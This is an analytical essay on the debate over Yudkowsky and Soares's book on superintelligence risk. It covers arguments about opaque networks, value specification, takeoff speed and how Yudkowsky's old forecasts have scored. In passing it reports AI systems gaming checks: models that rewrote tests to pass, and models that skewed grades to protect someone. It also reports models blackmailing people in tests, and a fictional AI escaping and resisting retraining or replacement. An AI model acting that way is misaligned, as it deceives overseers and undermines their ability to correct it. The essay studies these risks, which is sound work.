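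Harms, who works at MIRI, agreed that the essential dynamics of superintelligence do not depend on a particular architecture. He gave several reasons for discussing present systems anyway: readers know them, the details show that the writers know the subject, and they explain which tools developers have for aligning AIs. He also said they show how little researchers understand about the inside of an AI, which he called a "massive" reason why alignment is hard for the kinds of AI people build today. That last reason is hard to reconcile with his first claim, because if opacity is a massive part of the difficulty, a less opaque kind of AI should be easier to align.

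He rejected Collier's history. As he remembered it, the old argument was that nobody knew how to write the right values by hand, or how to write a process that would arrive at them. He did not recall Yudkowsky ever being optimistic about writing values by hand, or thinking that values only had to survive self-improvement. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay partly supports both accounts, because it discusses the risk of goals changing during self-improvement as well as the problem of opaque networks. The argument from opacity was therefore already present in 2008, and is not a recent replacement for one that failed.

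The other dispute was about speed. Collier's review originally said that everything else in the book depended on the intelligence explosion. Harms answered that Sable cannot improve itself much until humans have lost control, and that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story this way to show that their argument does not need an explosion. Collier then revised the review to refer to a fast takeoff, a rapid and sharp rise from subhuman to superhuman ability, and noted that Yudkowsky says his argument does not depend on that either.

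She conceded in the comments under Harms's post that her original wording was too extreme, but maintained that the book requires a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and its predecessors. In the book, Sable thinks for sixteen hours one night, works out how to change its own weights, and finds a plan for escaping. She asked why the lessons of containing earlier models would be useless if Sable's abilities are only stronger versions of theirs.

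Other readers challenged Collier on the details. One pointed out that human engineers had given Sable its unreadable way of reasoning, and that earlier models in the book had already thought about avoiding retraining. Collier replied that Sable later develops what is effectively a new language, which its overseers cannot understand. Another reader thought overseers could misunderstand even a model that reasoned in plain English, because if it acquired a sense of humour, an overseer without one could miss its sarcasm.

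Collier also had an objection that does not depend on speed. She doubted that every superintelligence would be "capable of taking over the world", although a misaligned one with that capability could do so by definition. Biologists had told her that the bioengineering in takeover stories would take many slow experiments. She also thought that much would depend on how people and other AIs responded, so no particular level of intelligence would be enough by itself.

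By the end, Collier and Harms were closer than their first posts suggest. Collier said she would agree that superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing us. Harms agreed that the book fails to show that it certainly would, and said that nobody can know in advance how good alignment methods will be by then. In the formula, that concession means the route can again affect the overall risk. The weights make almost no difference if the risk is 99% on every route, but a risk that is merely high could be 30% on one route and 80% on another.

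### Robustness or prior commitment

A conclusion may survive the loss of one reason because others support it. Suppose superintelligence could go wrong in three independent ways, each with a 50% chance. The chance that at least one of them happens is 87.5%. If somebody shows that one cannot happen, the chance falls to 75%. It is still reasonable to conclude that superintelligence is risky, but with less confidence. Someone whose confidence does not fall at all needs a new reason to make up the difference, and it is fair to ask when they found that reason.

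Yudkowsky does fairly well by this standard. He had published his worry about opaque networks by 2008, long before he needed it to explain why a different kind of AI was dangerous. At the time, though, he gave it as a reason to take another route. The field took the route he had called unsuitable for a safe AI, which by his own reasoning should have increased the danger, and he did become more pessimistic. His views have been more consistent than Collier allows, but only if the route matters.

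He has also publicly abandoned positions before. Commenting under an EA Forum copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, he pointed out that he had sharply changed MIRI's mission twice, first from building AI quickly to making it safe, and later from technical research to warning the world. These changes were difficult, and they are evidence that he can change his mind. But both times he came to think the situation was worse, so neither change shows what would convince him that it was better.

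The belief that superintelligence would be seriously dangerous looks robust. Several arguments supported it from early on, and people like Collier, who reject much of MIRI's reasoning, share it. Being nearly certain of disaster looks more like a prior commitment. It requires either that every route be almost equally deadly or that the present one almost certainly be deadly, and the second claim should depend heavily on what people have learned about trained networks. Kraus observes that Yudkowsky's pessimism has stayed stable since 2022, although much has changed in AI.

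### Whether there was ever a more readable alternative

Yudkowsky and Soares still regard trained networks as a bad choice. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, they say that their core arguments do not depend on whether people can understand intelligence, but they also call it an extremely bad idea to scale something like ChatGPT all the way to superintelligence. They think intelligence need not be so messy, and that people could in principle develop a mature science of it and solve alignment. These statements are compatible if any superintelligence built without such a science would be deadly, and a science of readable minds is how to avoid that. But that makes the choice of route central to any hope of a good outcome.

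In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn disputes the premise that a more readable route exists, arguing that the huge blocks of numbers that hold a neural network's weights may be the most readable form of general intelligence people can get. 1a3orn was responding to a complaint common on LessWrong that year, that modern AI consists of "giant inscrutable matrices".

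1a3orn argues that general intelligence probably requires a massive number of simple units connected together. Evolution made animals smarter by giving them more neurons. Humans evolved heads so large that childbirth became dangerous, and flying species, which could not carry the extra weight, evolved smaller neurons that packed more tightly into their skulls. Engineers spent decades building special systems for translation, speech and vision, and neural networks overtook them within a few years. 1a3orn does not call this proof, but asks anyone who expects another form of general intelligence to say what their theory predicts.

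Matrices are easy to work with compared with other connected systems that we know are possible. A computer updates them in orderly steps, and a researcher can copy every number exactly. Biological neurons fire at irregular times, which makes their behaviour much harder to follow. If engineers stored an AI's weights in physical artificial neurons, even reading the strength of one connection might be a major task. Emulations and brain-like AI would therefore probably be harder to inspect.

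1a3orn also blames much of the difficulty on the subject matter. Anything that predicts human writing as well as GPT-4 has to represent a great deal of the world, and such a representation is complicated in any format. Researchers had nevertheless found a unit in one network that responded to Catholicism, edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and redirected a maze-solving program with a single change to its activity. Kepler found his laws in Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions, which an astronomer in 1600 might have called inscrutable.

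The point about subject matter is convincing for knowledge but less so for goals. An AI might need billions of facts, more than any person could read, while the part that sets its goals stayed small and readable. Yudkowsky's old plan needed only the goal to be readable, and 1a3orn does not show that knowledge and goals can't be separated this way, but nobody has yet built a generally intelligent system that separates them.

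If 1a3orn is right, a readable seed AI should never have had much weight in the formula, and we learn little about the choices people actually had by comparing trained networks with it. This would not make networks safe. 1a3orn says the lack of an easier alternative could be very bad news, since it doesn't make the matrices easier to understand. If 1a3orn is right, leaving the present route could also increase the danger. Byrnes already expects the next kind of AI to be more dangerous than current LLMs, though he notes that someone who worries about LLMs might predict the same of future LLMs for the same reasons.

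Understanding an AI better would make it easier to make safe, but may also make it dangerous sooner. Soares argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that anyone who understood an AI well enough to align it would also see many ways to make it more capable. He guesses that the first big gains in capability would come before the first big gains in alignment.

### The charge that no evidence could count against it

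If the core case for risk does not depend on the route to superintelligence, correct predictions about the route cannot support it, just as Yudkowsky's expecting the wrong kind of machine cannot weaken it. His 2008 warning that powerful and opaque techniques might come first may be evidence of his foresight, but by this reasoning it does not strengthen the core case.

The same holds for evidence about how trained networks behave. Suppose a pessimist thinks catastrophe is 80% likely, and that the next generation of models is equally likely to behave well or badly. If bad behaviour would raise the estimate to 90%, good behaviour must lower it to 70%, because the two must average to today's 80%. A pessimist who would not lower the estimate after good behaviour therefore cannot consistently raise it after bad behaviour.

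Barnett and colleagues make a broader version of this charge in a November 2025 essay. They founded Mechanize, a company that hopes to automate all valuable work in the economy. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not anticipate language models or expect AI this capable to be so easy to make friendly. When critics bring up such surprises, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that their theories were always compatible with them. Barnett and colleagues consider a theory of deep learning practically unfalsifiable if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences, not earlier systems.

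Yudkowsky and Soares offer evidence from existing systems. The supplement lists models that blackmailed people in tests or cheated on coding tasks, chatbots that drove users to delusion, and xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say this is what they would expect of AIs with alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behaviour is distinctly human and rare. S.K. points instead to a version of ChatGPT that became obsessed with spirals, which few people do, and adds that human drives would be little comfort, since ordinary Germans came to support the Nazis.

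Barnett and colleagues also object to how Yudkowsky and Soares discount good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares say we can learn little from a chatbot's friendliness, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same logic, a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

The comparison is unfair in one respect. We trust the colleague largely because we know a lot about human beings, whereas what sort of thing a trained network is is the point in dispute. Suppose training would produce a consistently polite chatbot 95% of the time if it gave the model good goals, and 90% of the time if it gave the model bad ones. Politeness should then raise our confidence that the model's goals are good, but only slightly. More demanding tests should raise it further. Kindness would be better evidence of good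 goals in an em than in a chatbot, because we know what usually lies behind it in people.

S.K. has a better reply on the absence of murderous plots. No existing model could take over the world or survive without people, so one with terrible goals would gain nothing by trying. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that both sides expect no plots, so their absence is not evidence for either. S.K. answers the complaint that the theory fits any observation only by saying that nobody knows a goal that would be safe to give a superintelligence. That may be true, but S.K. does not name an observation that would count against the theory.

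Whether a theory is testable also depends on its rival. Yudkowsky's disagreement with people who expected AI to remain a collection of narrow tools can now be tested, and the general-purpose agents of 2026 favour his view. Barnett and colleagues also expect powerful agents, and differ from him mainly on whether people will be able to keep correcting them. Decisive evidence on that question may come too late to be useful. A claim that is hard to test can still be true, but 99% confidence in it is difficult to justify.

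Harms offered to bet on whether alignment researchers would agree that anyone has solved alignment for present models. He could win that bet without anyone learning whether a superintelligence would be deadly. A more useful commitment would be to name results that ought to lower the risk for trained networks in particular. For example, researchers might learn to predict from a model's weights how it will act in new situations, or a safety method might keep working without changes through several large jumps in ability. Barnett and colleagues should likewise name results that ought to raise the risk, because anyone who trusts patching can describe each new failure as one that the next version will fix.

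## Whether models that understand human values undercut the old argument

The best-known reason for expecting a superintelligence to have unintended goals is that human values are hard to get into a machine. Language models can now discuss those values fluently, and they usually follow a vague request in the way the user meant it. Some critics count this as a failed prediction, while MIRI's staff answer that nobody made it. Much of the quarrel comes from confusing three claims:

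- Understanding: a machine will not grasp what people value.
- Specification: people cannot put their values into a form that a machine could safely pursue.
- Caring: a machine will know what people value and will not act on it.

A robot tidying a desk might throw away a love letter for several reasons. It may not know that people keep such letters. It may know this but be programmed only to clear the desk. Or its makers may have tried to train it to respect the owner's wishes, but it ended up with some other aim. A language model that can explain why people keep love letters has the knowledge missing in the first case. That doesn't show that anyone could write a complete rule for tidying, or that the model would leave the letter alone when nobody was checking.

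### The three claims in the early texts

Yudkowsky's 2007 post *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is about specifying what you want. Your mother is in a burning building, and you have a mindless device that brings about whatever outcome you describe. If you ask for her to be far from the centre of the building, the device may fling her out of it. If you add that she must live, she may still be horribly burned. Yudkowsky concluded that a safe wish would have to contain all the judgements you would make about the result. He thought there were many of these, but a finite number, since your brain holds them.

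*Magical Categories* combines the problem of specifying human values with the problem of getting a machine to understand them. *Seq Rerun Magical Categories*, part of a volunteer reread of Yudkowsky's old posts, dates it to 24 August 2008 and summarises it as a warning that people underestimate how complex their own categories are. Yudkowsky was answering Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had proposed training machines to recognise human happiness and then making that happiness the goal of more intelligent machines. Hibbard had complained that Yudkowsky assumed a machine too stupid to make distinctions that any person finds trivial.

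Yudkowsky replied with a story whose source he had never found. In the story, US Army researchers trained a neural network on fifty photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and fifty of trees alone, and it learned to sort them perfectly. But the photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky wrote that the real problem is "one of communication", and that novices mistake it for one of forcing an AI to obey. He argued that no training data people could give an AI in its "childhood" would fully define a category like "good".

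Yudkowsky did not think this ignorance would last. In a comment under the post, in a discussion that included Shane Legg, he clearly stated the caring claim fifteen years before GPT-4. He wrote that an unfriendly AI, if it was intelligent enough, would form highly accurate models of human moral reasoning and use them to work out what it could make people believe and do. "Things that some humans approve of" would be a natural category for such an AI, but the category would also include bribes and deception.

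People usually trace the fragility of value to *Value Is Fragile*, which Yudkowsky posted in January 2009. He argued that a future shaped by almost all of our values could still be worthless if one was missing. Without boredom, for example, people might spend eternity "replaying a single highly optimized experience". This is a claim about how exactly our values must be specified. Katja Grace has objected that his examples are rather special ways of being slightly wrong. Deleting boredom is a small change to a list of values, but so is giving it 5% less weight, and the post gives little reason to think the second change would be ruinous.

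*Superintelligence* has separate chapters on whether an AI would care what its programmers meant and on how they could specify the right goal. In the chapter on whether doom is the default outcome, Bostrom describes an AI that is given the goal of making people smile and paralyses their facial muscles into smiles. It may understand that its programmers meant something else, but its goal is not to do what they meant. The chapter on giving an AI values explains why the right goal would be so hard to write. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so programmers would have to define it using things a computer can process. Bostrom considered several solutions, including letting the AI learn values from evidence, or giving it a temporary goal and replacing that once it had better concepts. But he warned programmers not to wait until the AI could easily understand what they meant,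 because by then it might resist any change to its goals.

The early writers expected a superintelligence to understand human values, but they thought this understanding would probably come too late to help anyone specify those values. In 2010, someone remarked that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Yudkowsky replied "Well said" and added that he would try to remember the line.

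### Barnett's essay

In October 2023 Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 should make MIRI more optimistic. He was disputing the claim that human values would be hard to specify, and he noted at the top that he was not accusing MIRI of having thought that AI would fail to understand them.

Barnett saw the old problem as producing an explicit function that rates how good any outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person would. An AI might understand values without giving anyone such a function, because it could lie or say nothing. GPT-4 gave sensible answers to ethical questions and followed what people intended rather than their literal words. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a more advanced model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as the function. This would provide a suitable function for an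 AI to care about, but it would not make any AI care about it.

Barnett collected passages to show that MIRI had considered this difficult. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk he used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, and explained that Mickey's objective left out many other things he cared about. He also said that the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and properly connecting the AI's decisions to the result. Barnett concluded that MIRI had expected both parts to be hard and that one had turned out easier.

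Barnett anticipated the reply that human-level judgement was never good enough. Yudkowsky, in his story of the burning building, asked for the judgements "you would make", which an ordinary human brain contains. Barnett thought it unfair to hold language models to a superhuman standard of ethics that the old examples did not require.

A year later Barnett said he had worded the essay carelessly, and he restated its main point. He recalled that around 2015 many people in AI safety imagined giving an AI a precise goal with a subtle flaw, which the AI would then pursue to a catastrophic extreme. The language models he knew did not usually behave like that. For example, a model asked to make as many paperclips as it can does not conclude that the user would sacrifice their family for more.

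### What "doesn't care" used to mean

Soares had written that the "lion's share" of the alignment problem was directing a powerful mind toward any chosen goal at all, rather than choosing the goal. He did not particularly recall anyone arguing that an AI would fail to understand human values. He remembered people saying that it could of course work them out by reading Wikipedia, and that the hard part was making it care. Another defender of Yudkowsky said he had explained this about once every two weeks for a decade.

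Yudkowsky later added a disclaimer to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. According to two readers who reviewed Barnett's essay, he denied that the story was a parable about AI and said it made a narrower point about the complexity of human values. One reader found the denial implausible, and the other still preferred to read the story as a "glorious parable". The device in the story has no mind, which supports his denial, but he was already writing about how to build a safe AI, so readers had good reason to apply the story to AI.

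MIRI's defenders most often quote the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care", the title of Bensinger's 2013 essay. Bensinger imagined programmers who write an AI's goal before they fully understand human values. The AI becomes intelligent enough to understand those values perfectly but still pursues the goal they wrote. The programmers cannot avoid this by telling it to become friendly once it knows what that means, because they have to write that instruction in code too. As Barnett pointed out, Bensinger's genie cares too much about the goal it received and doesn't care what its makers had in mind.

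Today the slogan usually means that a network trained on a good goal might learn to pursue a different one. A correct specification would have solved the problem in Bensinger's story, but it would not solve this one. MIRI's defenders are right that caring was always part of the argument, but the early claim that an AI would not care about human values often depended on those values being hard to specify.

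The newer version of the argument already appeared in the old texts. In a research agenda that Barnett quotes, MIRI compared AI with humans, who understand why evolution made sex pleasant but use contraception anyway. MIRI wrote that it was not enough for a system to work out the intended goals, because its makers also had to build it to pursue them. In the next paragraph, MIRI also called it "implausible if not impossible" to write out the operators' full intentions in a form that a machine could read.

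### How far each side is right

MIRI's defenders are right about what a superintelligence would understand, but not about the order in which AI would gain abilities. Bensinger has said that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people in general science, and that this changed some of their models of AI. One of Barnett's reviewers explained why the order matters. People used to assume that only a superintelligence could turn human values into a convenient form, which was no use to them because a superintelligence would kill them. Now a much weaker system can do it roughly, without killing everyone.

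Barnett has the stronger case about past arguments on specification. Yudkowsky called communication "the real problem", and the broom in Soares's example fails because Mickey left things out. *Magical Categories* also underestimated how much a network could learn from examples. Yudkowsky mocked the idea of learning to play chess by training a network on winning and losing sequences of moves. Eight years later, DeepMind reported that one of AlphaGo's networks won 85% of its games against the strongest open-source Go program without searching ahead. Networks have since learned human concepts from examples much better than he expected, though they can still learn the wrong feature, as in the tank story.

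How much language models' understanding of human values should change someone's mind depends on how much of the difficulty they thought lay in specifying an acceptable goal. Suppose a good outcome requires that people specify such a goal and that the AI adopts it. Someone who gave these independent chances of 30% and 20% would have put a good outcome at 6%. If language models raise the chance of an acceptable specification to 90%, the total triples to 18%, and that person is still very worried. Someone who agreed with Soares that specification was the easy part might have started with 95% and 20%, or 19% overall. Perfect specification would raise that only to 20%. The dispute over old blog posts therefore has practical consequences, because MIRI's leaders can say they have little to revise only if they thought specification was easy, and their published work suggests that they did not.

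Specification has not become easy in every sense. Another reply to Barnett was that the harder an AI searches for the best way to achieve a goal, the more exact the goal has to be. If a language model wrongly approves one harmful plan in every thousand, it has about a 1% chance of approving at least one of ten harmful plans. But if a much more powerful AI searches through a million harmful plans, it will find about a thousand that the model approves, and it may prefer some of these to any harmless plan. A model can therefore judge plans as well as an ordinary person and still be unsafe to use as the target of such a search.

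One of Yudkowsky's defenders also argued that present models know what people approve of now, but not what they would want after long reflection and with all the facts. This is true, but requiring an AI to know that sets a higher standard than keeping everyone alive. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that by alignment he meant only a method that would not kill literally everyone, not one that matched exact human values. The same defender conceded that a more modest plan looked better than it had in 2008. Developers might teach an AI a concept such as "being helpful" well enough for it to supervise smarter systems, without first teaching it everything that people value.

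### From a near miss to a wide one

Yudkowsky acknowledged in a private channel in 2025 that the new book relies less on the fragility of value, because he thinks present methods are too crude to achieve even a near miss. Bensinger quoted the remark to show that MIRI had taken account of modern machine learning, and said that the situation looked "a lot more dire" than in 2010.

The remark replaces one argument with another. If trained networks miss human values by as much as Yudkowsky now expects, nobody will get close enough to perfection for the fragility of value to matter much. The old examples of a future without boredom would then no longer support the forecast, which would have to rest on the new argument.

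Yudkowsky's account also has to explain why today's models behave as well as they do. An AI that had learned only crude approximations of what people want would probably fail often on unusual requests, yet language models handle many of them well. Yudkowsky's answer is that a superintelligence will face choices far less familiar than anything a chatbot user asks for. That is plausible, but it makes his account compatible with both good behaviour in ordinary cases and disaster in extreme ones. He needs evidence about how models' behaviour changes in unfamiliar situations.

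### MacAskill's review and the reply

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, reviewed the book on X in September 2025. He wrote that he had hoped for a worldview with "meaningful updates" in light of recent machine learning and earlier criticism, but did not get one. Collier had made a similar complaint that month, but MacAskill focused on whether the argument from training was good.

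Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training with evolution, which in effect trained people to pass on their genes but produced people who use birth control. MacAskill thought the comparison was fine for showing beginners that you do not automatically get what you train for, but a bad guide to how hard alignment is. Evolution was not a process designed to make creatures that would keep maximising their genetic success in new surroundings. AI developers can test a model in a wide range of situations, including ones they design to make it fail. They can also adjust its behaviour in fine detail, look inside it to a limited extent, and train it not to seek power.

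He also objected to arguing from the number of possible goals. Most directions in which you can fire a gun will miss the target, but you can infer little from that about your chances of hitting it if you aim. Max Harms of MIRI agreed that the number of possible goals proves little by itself. Harms thought the argument also needs the premise that developers aim badly, which makes the question one about their methods.

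In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Bensinger answered that the case did not rest on the analogy to evolution, and he restated it without the analogy. He argued that training a mind to succeed tends to give it many internal drives that happen to balance out to success in training. He saw signs of this in current models, including strange drives that their developers tried to remove. He added that developers usually suppress a problem without finding its cause, so a model may behave well until, for example, a user switches to Portuguese.

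This is a better argument than the comparison with evolution because observations could count against it. If researchers found and removed the causes of bad behaviour, and the models then behaved well in languages and situations absent from training, Bensinger's last step would fail. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Zvi Mowshowitz called it reasonable to argue that Yudkowsky and Soares should have changed their views more. But he thought it simply incorrect to call their arguments outdated, because the two had considered the new evidence and explained why it did not change their conclusion.

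MacAskill also distinguished imperfect alignment from catastrophic misalignment. He suggested that an AI that wanted only paperclips might still be safe if it preferred a guaranteed supply to a gamble on taking over the world. Bensinger replied that taking control might be the less risky choice for a sufficiently powerful AI, since people who stayed in charge could replace it. Mowshowitz thought MacAskill had ignored the book's main thesis, that an imperfectly aligned superintelligence is catastrophically misaligned.

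Harms at first agreed with Mowshowitz, but changed his mind when he realised that an imperfectly aligned AI might still be willing to let people correct it, and they could then gradually repair its other faults. He called the distinction "vital" and apologised for having dismissed it, though he doubted that companies would produce such an AI without taking far more care than they were. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* discusses the same possibility in response to the worry that trained AIs will be too alien to be safe. The paper is part of a plan to control AIs' motivations and options well enough to use their work in making the next generation safe. AIs used this way might not need to share all our values.

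In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bensinger also took MacAskill to be much more relaxed about AI than he was, and apologised for the possible misunderstanding in a note at the top. MacAskill replied under the LessWrong copy that he thought a range of roughly 1% to 40% for the risk of AI takeover was reasonable, with his own estimate towards the lower end. Bensinger had explained that MIRI considers work on current models insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that all such work, including work done with the help of more advanced AI, would be insufficient. Bensinger had already argued that this more advanced AI would be either too weak to solve the problem or too dangerous to trust, but he called this a "basic guess", which is not enough to support near-certainty.

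Someone can agree with Barnett about specification and still think the risk is large. According to Mowshowitz, the writer John Pressman thinks people have already solved the problem of loading human values into a machine, but still agrees that the world is on course to fail badly.

### Training for a high score

Pessimists can also base their case on how models are trained, without appealing to evolution or the fragility of human values. Paul Christiano has long worried that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models will learn to game the grading.

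A programming task shows how this can happen. A company wants a model to repair a faulty program and gives it a high score if the program passes automatic tests. The model can get full marks by either repairing the fault or altering the tests. If altering the tests is easier, training will make the model more likely to do it again. A commenter under *Contra Collier on IABIED* gives two real cases: Claude models that rewrote tests to pass them, and OpenAI's o3, which rewrote an evaluation that its makers had accidentally made impossible.

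The early writers foresaw much of this. The network in the tank story also scored perfectly for the wrong reason, and Yudkowsky's 2008 comment explained why deception would be useful to an AI that tracked human approval. But the network in the story had no concept of a tank, whereas a model that alters the tests can usually explain exactly what the user wanted. Its failure is therefore one of motivation rather than understanding.

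The early writers also did not expect the flaw to arise in quite this way. In their typical story, programmers write one mistaken goal and a superintelligence pursues it to the letter. Here developers grade the model's behaviour millions of times instead of writing it a goal, and the model acquires whatever habits the grades reward. Developers no longer have to write down human values, but they still have to grade answers correctly, so the specification problem returns in the grading. They can use a language model as the grader, much as Barnett suggested, but the model in training will then be rewarded for finding that grader's mistakes.

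Christiano spent years arguing against Yudkowsky's view that takeoff would be sudden, and he reaches an alarming conclusion without assuming a seed AI or the fragility of value.

An experiment by Anthropic doesn't fit neatly with either Barnett's picture or MIRI's. According to Changing Lanes' *Book Review*, researchers asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a bad grade would get the transcript's author punished. The models gave good grades about 74% of the time. When the researchers said that a good grade would get the author punished instead, the figure fell to 3%. The models behaved as if they cared about sparing someone, a recognisably human value that they had not been asked to apply. But Barnett's proposal depends on models reporting honestly how good something is, and these models changed their reports to protect the author.

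## How the early forecasts have been scored

Since 2022 several people have tried to grade the early writers as forecasters instead of arguing over single quotations. Most of them graded Yudkowsky, partly because he published an essay in April 2022 saying that humanity had almost no chance of surviving AI and could at best "die with dignity". Readers who could not judge his arguments themselves had reason to ask how his earlier predictions had turned out.

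### Garfinkel's list

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, thought Yudkowsky's essay had influenced people mainly because of who wrote it, since it contained few new arguments. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) collected predictions by Yudkowsky that he considered dramatic and overconfident. He called the examples cherry-picked, said a full review would make Yudkowsky look better, and gave himself about a 50% chance of later wanting to correct something.

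The oldest example is Yudkowsky's forecast about nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. Until at least 1999, when he was about twenty, he expected it to arrive suddenly and to destroy humanity by default. A projection he cited put its arrival at about 2035, and he believed Drexler was then saying 2013, but he guessed "no later than 2010". He wanted superintelligence to come first because he saw no other way to survive. Garfinkel thinks this fear was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI.

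In 2001 the institute guessed that its own AI would surpass human beings between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. It had begun to design a programming language called Flare for this AI, and expected it to solve problems that no other language realistically could. As late as 2005 Yudkowsky was looking for a handful of brilliant programmers to build an AI from his latest theory. Garfinkel knew of no promising later work that built on these designs, though he admitted that he had only skimmed some of the documents. One of Yudkowsky's defenders pointed out that Garfinkel had not quoted the institute's caveat that its dates were "only a guess" and depended heavily on funding.

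Garfinkel's third example, from the debate with Hanson, combines a claim about who would build the first powerful AI with a claim about speed. Yudkowsky said he tended to picture "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, an ordinary-sized team would add a few deep insights of its own to published work and write a program smart enough to reprogram itself, leading to an intelligence explosion. When Hanson asked about economic output growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week, Yudkowsky said this sounded wrong except for the very end of the process. He suggested it would take some years of work to reach a critical point, followed by growth of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI had nanotechnology, and more after that. Garfinkel thought the prediction would very likely fail but did not count it as settled.

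Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, but Garfinkel thought the case Yudkowsky had published by then had too many gaps to support that estimate. He also thought Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on "coherence arguments", which use theorems about consistent preferences to predict how a powerful AI would behave. Garfinkel had found no place where Yudkowsky took account of this track record.

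The list mostly documents a habit of confident forecasting. Only the basement scenario bears much on the expected route to superintelligence, because the nanotechnology forecast concerns another technology and the institute's dates are a forecast of timing attached to a plan.

One commenter compared the exercise to digging up somebody's school essays, and noted that Yudkowsky's website disowns everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier. Garfinkel answered that very few people of that age conclude that a technology will kill everyone within a decade and then found an organisation to prevent it. Richard Ngo objected on different grounds, arguing that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that most people with cleaner records have them because they never made big claims.

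After the discussion, Garfinkel listed four changes he would make to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. First, he would either defend or drop his conclusion about how far to defer to Yudkowsky, because he had named considerations on both sides without weighing them. Second, he would explain where the examples came from. A few years earlier, he had read old papers and mailing lists and formed the impression that a dramatic, confident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and he then used the examples that came to mind. He had meant to present them as the main beliefs of each stage, but was not sure he could defend that. Third, on fast takeoff, he would claim only that high confidence in it was unreasonable in the early and mid-2000s, when its supporters had not yet answered many possible objections. Fourth, he would add caveats to the example about coherence arguments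 or remove it. He still thought Yudkowsky's record showed a substantial bias towards dramatic predictions.

### Scoring the 2008 debate

In 2023 1a3orn, the blogger who defended the readability of neural networks, tried to avoid cherry-picking by grading only the book of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, which runs to more than 700 pages and includes a 2011 live debate and some later summaries. 1a3orn considered only questions on which strong evidence had arrived since, and asked whether that evidence would have surprised Hanson's readers or Yudkowsky's more. The answer seemed fairly clear for five questions.

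| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | 1a3orn's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, the hand-built store of common sense, promising? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will emulation or other AI come first? | Other AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Can AIs easily exchange what they have learned? | No | Yes, once designs converge | Hanson |
| Will an improvement to one AI help the others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
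| What matters more, better algorithms or more computing power? | Algorithms | Computing power, along with knowledge | Hanson |

Yudkowsky proposed testing programs like Cyc by replacing every English name in them with a random string and seeing what they could still do. A chess computer would play as well as before, but he thought Cyc would keep only some logic and perhaps the ability to count. Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge, but the leading ones have not needed to.

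Yudkowsky expected AI projects to share few improvements, because almost every project at the AI conferences of the time had a different design. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start with many designs and then settle on one, as cars did after an early period when some ran on steam. AI did settle, first on neural networks and then largely on the transformer, so a better way to train one company's model will usually work for its competitors' models too.

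The verdict on whether AI systems can exchange what they have learned is less certain. 1a3orn pointed out that developers adapt language models to handle images and can merge two related image generators by averaging their weights. Commenters answered that averaging works only for networks that share the early part of their training, and that companies mostly train new models from scratch. One commenter would have given the point to Yudkowsky. Developers can also train one model on another's answers, but that is closer to teaching than to copying knowledge between models.

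The question about computing power drew the longest argument. Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind about as smart as a person could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even from 1996. But the network that won the image recognition contest in 2012 depended on graphics chips, which let its makers train a much larger network. By 1a3orn's account, the computing power used in training then doubled every six months until 2020. One defender of Yudkowsky thought that sending the research papers that explain the transformer back to 2008 would help more than sending modern chips, because people who knew what to do with powerful chips would have bought or built them. Another observed that running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, and that small language models already ran on laptops. 1a3orn replied that those models were much less capable than the best ones,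 could not go on learning, and ran on laptops from 2023.

Yudkowsky says AI has needed so much computing power because of researchers' limits, not because of anything basic about computer science. He may be right, and Byrnes's guess that one gaming graphics card is enough would support him. But he could offer this defence however much computing power the companies used, and anyone who relied on his estimate in 2008 would have expected a very different decade.

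1a3orn found two more questions too ambiguous to decide. The first was whether an AI would need accumulated human knowledge. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games and played better than the versions that had used them, which Yudkowsky counted in his favour. Hanson answered that his view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly without such knowledge. Language models fit Hanson's view better, since they train on a large part of what people have written. The second question was whether progress comes from a few insights or from many small improvements. 1a3orn thought GPT-4 came from many small improvements, while a commenter thought it was mostly GPT-3 with more computing power and a lot of engineering.

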